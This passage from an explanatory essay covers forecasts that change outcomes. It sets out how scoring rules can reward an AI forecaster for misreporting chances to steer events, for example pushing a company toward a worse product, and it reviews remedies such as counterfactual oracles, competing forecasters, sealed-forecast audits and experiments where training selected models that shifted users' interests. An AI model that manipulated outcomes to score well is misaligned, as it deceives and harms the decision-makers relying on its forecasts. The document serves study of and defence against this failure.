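Chan also studies forecasts that push events back toward 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The forecaster then scores better by sounding less sure. For a candidate with an 80% chance before the forecast, the forecaster in Chan's model without audits scores best by reporting about 68%, which makes the true chance 76%. An accurate forecast, one that matches the chance it produces, would be about 73%. Whether the score rewards exaggeration or caution depends on how people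 respond, which the auditor may not know.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying entirely on the audit. The forecaster then gains nothing from a predictable outcome and only has to avoid the penalty. This might work for a human expert on a salary, but Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system. A developer could add one to the training objective, but calculating it would require already knowing the original chance, which would make the forecast unnecessary.

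### Forecasts for each possible response

Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each response people might make. The Covid-19 forecast that no single number could get right becomes easy in this form, because the forecaster can predict many cases without social distancing and few with it. Boeken and colleagues show that such a conditional forecast has a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through people's response and nothing else affects both the response and the outcome.

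The responses must be specific enough that the forecast affects the outcome only through which response is chosen. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. Even once she has chosen a restaurant, the forecast can influence which dish she orders, and therefore how much she enjoys her lunch.

Even with a complete list of responses, the forecaster can influence which one people choose. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the higher forecast chance of success. Product A has a 50% chance and product B a 25% chance. An honest forecaster gets A launched and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for A and 25% for B gets B launched and has a better expected score, 0.1875.

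The company has halved its chance of success, yet the only forecast anyone can check is exactly right. Nobody launches A, so its outcome is never observed. An auditor could collect a thousand such launches and find no bias. To find it, the company would have to launch some products against the forecaster's advice.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, except one that always gives the same score, rewards correct conditional forecasts for every way people might choose a response. Their proof uses a decision-maker who picks a hard-to-predict action when the forecasts are nearly correct and an easier-to-predict one otherwise. Such a decision-maker would be rare, but the theorem means that any remedy must either restrict how people choose or use more information than one forecast and one outcome.

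One of their remedies gives the forecaster a stake in the decision. The score is the decision-maker's benefit plus a small bonus for accuracy:

score = U + Δ × accuracy

Both U and the accuracy score run from 0 to 1, and Δ must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions. If a successful launch is worth 1 and a failure 0, the products differ by 0.25 in expected benefit, so Δ could be 0.2. If accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while steering the company to B has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 ≈ 0.41. This method requires the company to write down its benefit in advance, know roughly how much its options differ in expected benefit, and always follow the forecast. Even then, the forecast for the rejected product may be wrong.

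The other remedy subtracts the unpredictability from the score, leaving only the inaccuracy. This requires several outcomes under the same forecast and response. If n cases follow a forecast f and a share s of them are successes, the estimate is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average this equals (q − f)², which no forecaster can improve by making events easier to predict. Single estimates are noisy and can be negative. For example, four successes in ten after a forecast of 30% give 0.01 − 0.027 = −0.017. The method needs at least two comparable cases for each response, so it cannot score a forecast of one election. It also gives all accurate forecasts the same score on average, including both 10% and 90% in the bank-run example.

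An older remedy, which Boeken and colleagues also examine, is to choose the response partly at random and divide the score by the probability of that response. If the company has a 10% chance of launching A and does launch it, the score for A is multiplied by ten. The forecaster's expected total score is the same however they shift the probabilities of the responses, so they gain nothing by influencing the choice. But the company must sometimes launch a product it expects to fail, and few hospitals or governments could accept the equivalent.

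### Scoring only the forecasts nobody read

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to restore McCarthy's condition for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Each answer from a *counterfactual oracle* has a small, random chance of being hidden. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no score. The oracle is therefore scored only on outcomes its answer could not have affected, so the original proof applies.

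Random withholding sets the oracle's incentive as well as measuring the influence of its answers. The oracle therefore predicts the baseline outcome, which is what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been (the baseline) plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. Once the network has learned the baselines, its public forecast for any profitable company is too low by 30% of the baseline. For example, a company with a baseline of 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate.

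The design also depends on what people do when an answer is hidden. If they ask another AI system the same question, its answer may change the outcome, and the first system may take this into account. It would be hard to prevent people from doing this now that many competing chatbots answer the same questions. The outcome must also be measurable in the hidden cases. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone must try the treatment without having seen the forecast. If only 5% of answers are hidden, the system must make 20 forecasts for every one it can learn from.

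### Competing forecasters

Hudson's remedy is to score each forecaster against its rivals. With two forecasters, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. If one makes the outcome easier to predict, both become more accurate, and the gain cancels out.

In the product launch example, suppose the company believes whichever forecaster is more optimistic about each product. One forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B, and the other reports the true 50% and 25%. The company launches A. The honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and the dishonest one 0.34, so the dishonest one loses by 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own reports) the company picks the best action and all the forecasts for that action are accurate. He also proves that no other kind of score that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee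 this. Adding the company's benefit to the score avoids this restriction because it favours successes over failures.

The main weakness of Hudson's approach is that it assumes all the forecasters know the true chances. Real forecasters have different information, and Hudson leaves that case to future work. Forecasters who can share their winnings might also collude. Forecasts about the actions not taken can still be wrong, though a rival can exploit a large error.

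Competition encourages accurate forecasts only if rewards depend on the margin between scores, not just the ranking. Paleka and colleagues describe a contest in which one hidden fact affects every question. Suppose that each event has a 2/3 chance of happening if there is a recession and a 1/3 chance if there isn't, and that a recession is as likely as not. A calibrated forecaster answers 50% to every question and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Someone who always answers 2/3 has a worse expected score, 0.278, but will probably beat the calibrated forecaster in a long contest if there is a recession. Someone who always answers 1/3 will probably win if there isn't. Rewarding only first place can therefore encourage extreme forecasts even when nobody can influence the events.

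### Training that takes the outcome as given

Whether an AI system learns to exploit its influence depends on how its developers train it. Ordinary gradient training looks at an outcome that has already happened and adjusts the model in the direction that would have improved its score on that outcome. For the start-up, the average slope of the Brier score in this calculation is

2(p − q)

which is zero only when the forecast is accurate, at 40%. The full slope, counting the effect of the report on the true chance, has an extra term:

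2(p − q) + 0.3(1 − 2p)

At 40% this equals 0.06, so a method that followed the full slope would keep lowering the forecast until it reached 32.5%. Ordinary gradient training leaves out the extra term, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that it settles on fixed points under suitable conditions. They also find that a prediction market's price ends up close to a fixed point if every trader is small.

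Such training does not select fixed points by their effects, so it can settle on a bad one. In the bank-run example, a newspaper that repeatedly replaces its forecast with the true chance of a run given that forecast will settle at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above.

Other common methods can bring the incentive back. Reinforcement learning often uses policy gradients, which make a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, including reports that scored well by changing the outcome. Developers who compare several models on live questions and keep the best scorer also favour such reports. Hudson adds that customers could do the same by staying with the vendor whose forecasts scored best. Training on past events gives a model no chance to practise influencing outcomes, but a capable model might still pursue a good score later in ways that were impossible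 during training.

Trial and error would struggle to find the incentive when influence is weak, though a model that could reason about its influence would not need trials. With an influence of 0.3, reporting 32.5% instead of 40% improves the expected score by only 0.00225. An experimenter would need about 59,000 independent start-ups for each report to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% level. With an influence of 0.5, the gain from reporting 0% is 0.04, and about 830 start-ups for each report would be enough.

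### Whether trained systems exploit the incentive

Scoring rules have stopped rewarding accurate forecasts in small artificial tests. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which a simple model predicted two random numbers, each averaging zero. The best honest prediction was zero for both. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would stop varying in the next round and become easy to predict.

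Models that used only ordinary gradient training passed the test because they did not make their own later questions easier. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. The scoring rule was the same, but selection favoured copies that made their later questions easier. In a related test, Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, also sometimes failed, although the researchers had set it to pursue only immediate rewards.

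Krueger and colleagues then simulated a service that recommends content. Population-based training made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did. The researchers also tried moving the models between separate copies of the environment so that no model benefited from its own earlier influence. This removed the problem in the simple tests but worked poorly in this simulation.

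Hudson tested conditional forecasts in an invented setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. He trained models on the full gradient, including the effect of their forecasts on the decision. The models became more accurate for the actions taken but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's benefit stopped growing. Training two sets of predictions against each other prevented this. It also reversed the behaviour in models that had already learned it, faster than training that only removed the incentive.

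Hudson deliberately built the incentive into the training, so his results show what such training produces, not how often developers use it. Krueger and colleagues' result is more worrying in this respect, because their models found the exploit through a standard selection method. But neither study used a language model or real events. The theorems establish what a forecaster would gain by exploiting its influence, but these experiments did not test whether any deployed AI forecaster does so.

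An auditor could test whether a system exploits its forecasts' influence on outcomes by telling it, truthfully, that some randomly chosen forecasts will stay sealed until the outcome is known and that the rest will be published. If forecasts in both groups were too extreme, that would suggest ordinary miscalibration. If only the published ones were, the system might be exploiting its influence, or it might be allowing for that influence but overestimating it. Comparing outcomes in the two groups would measure the influence and help distinguish these two explanations.
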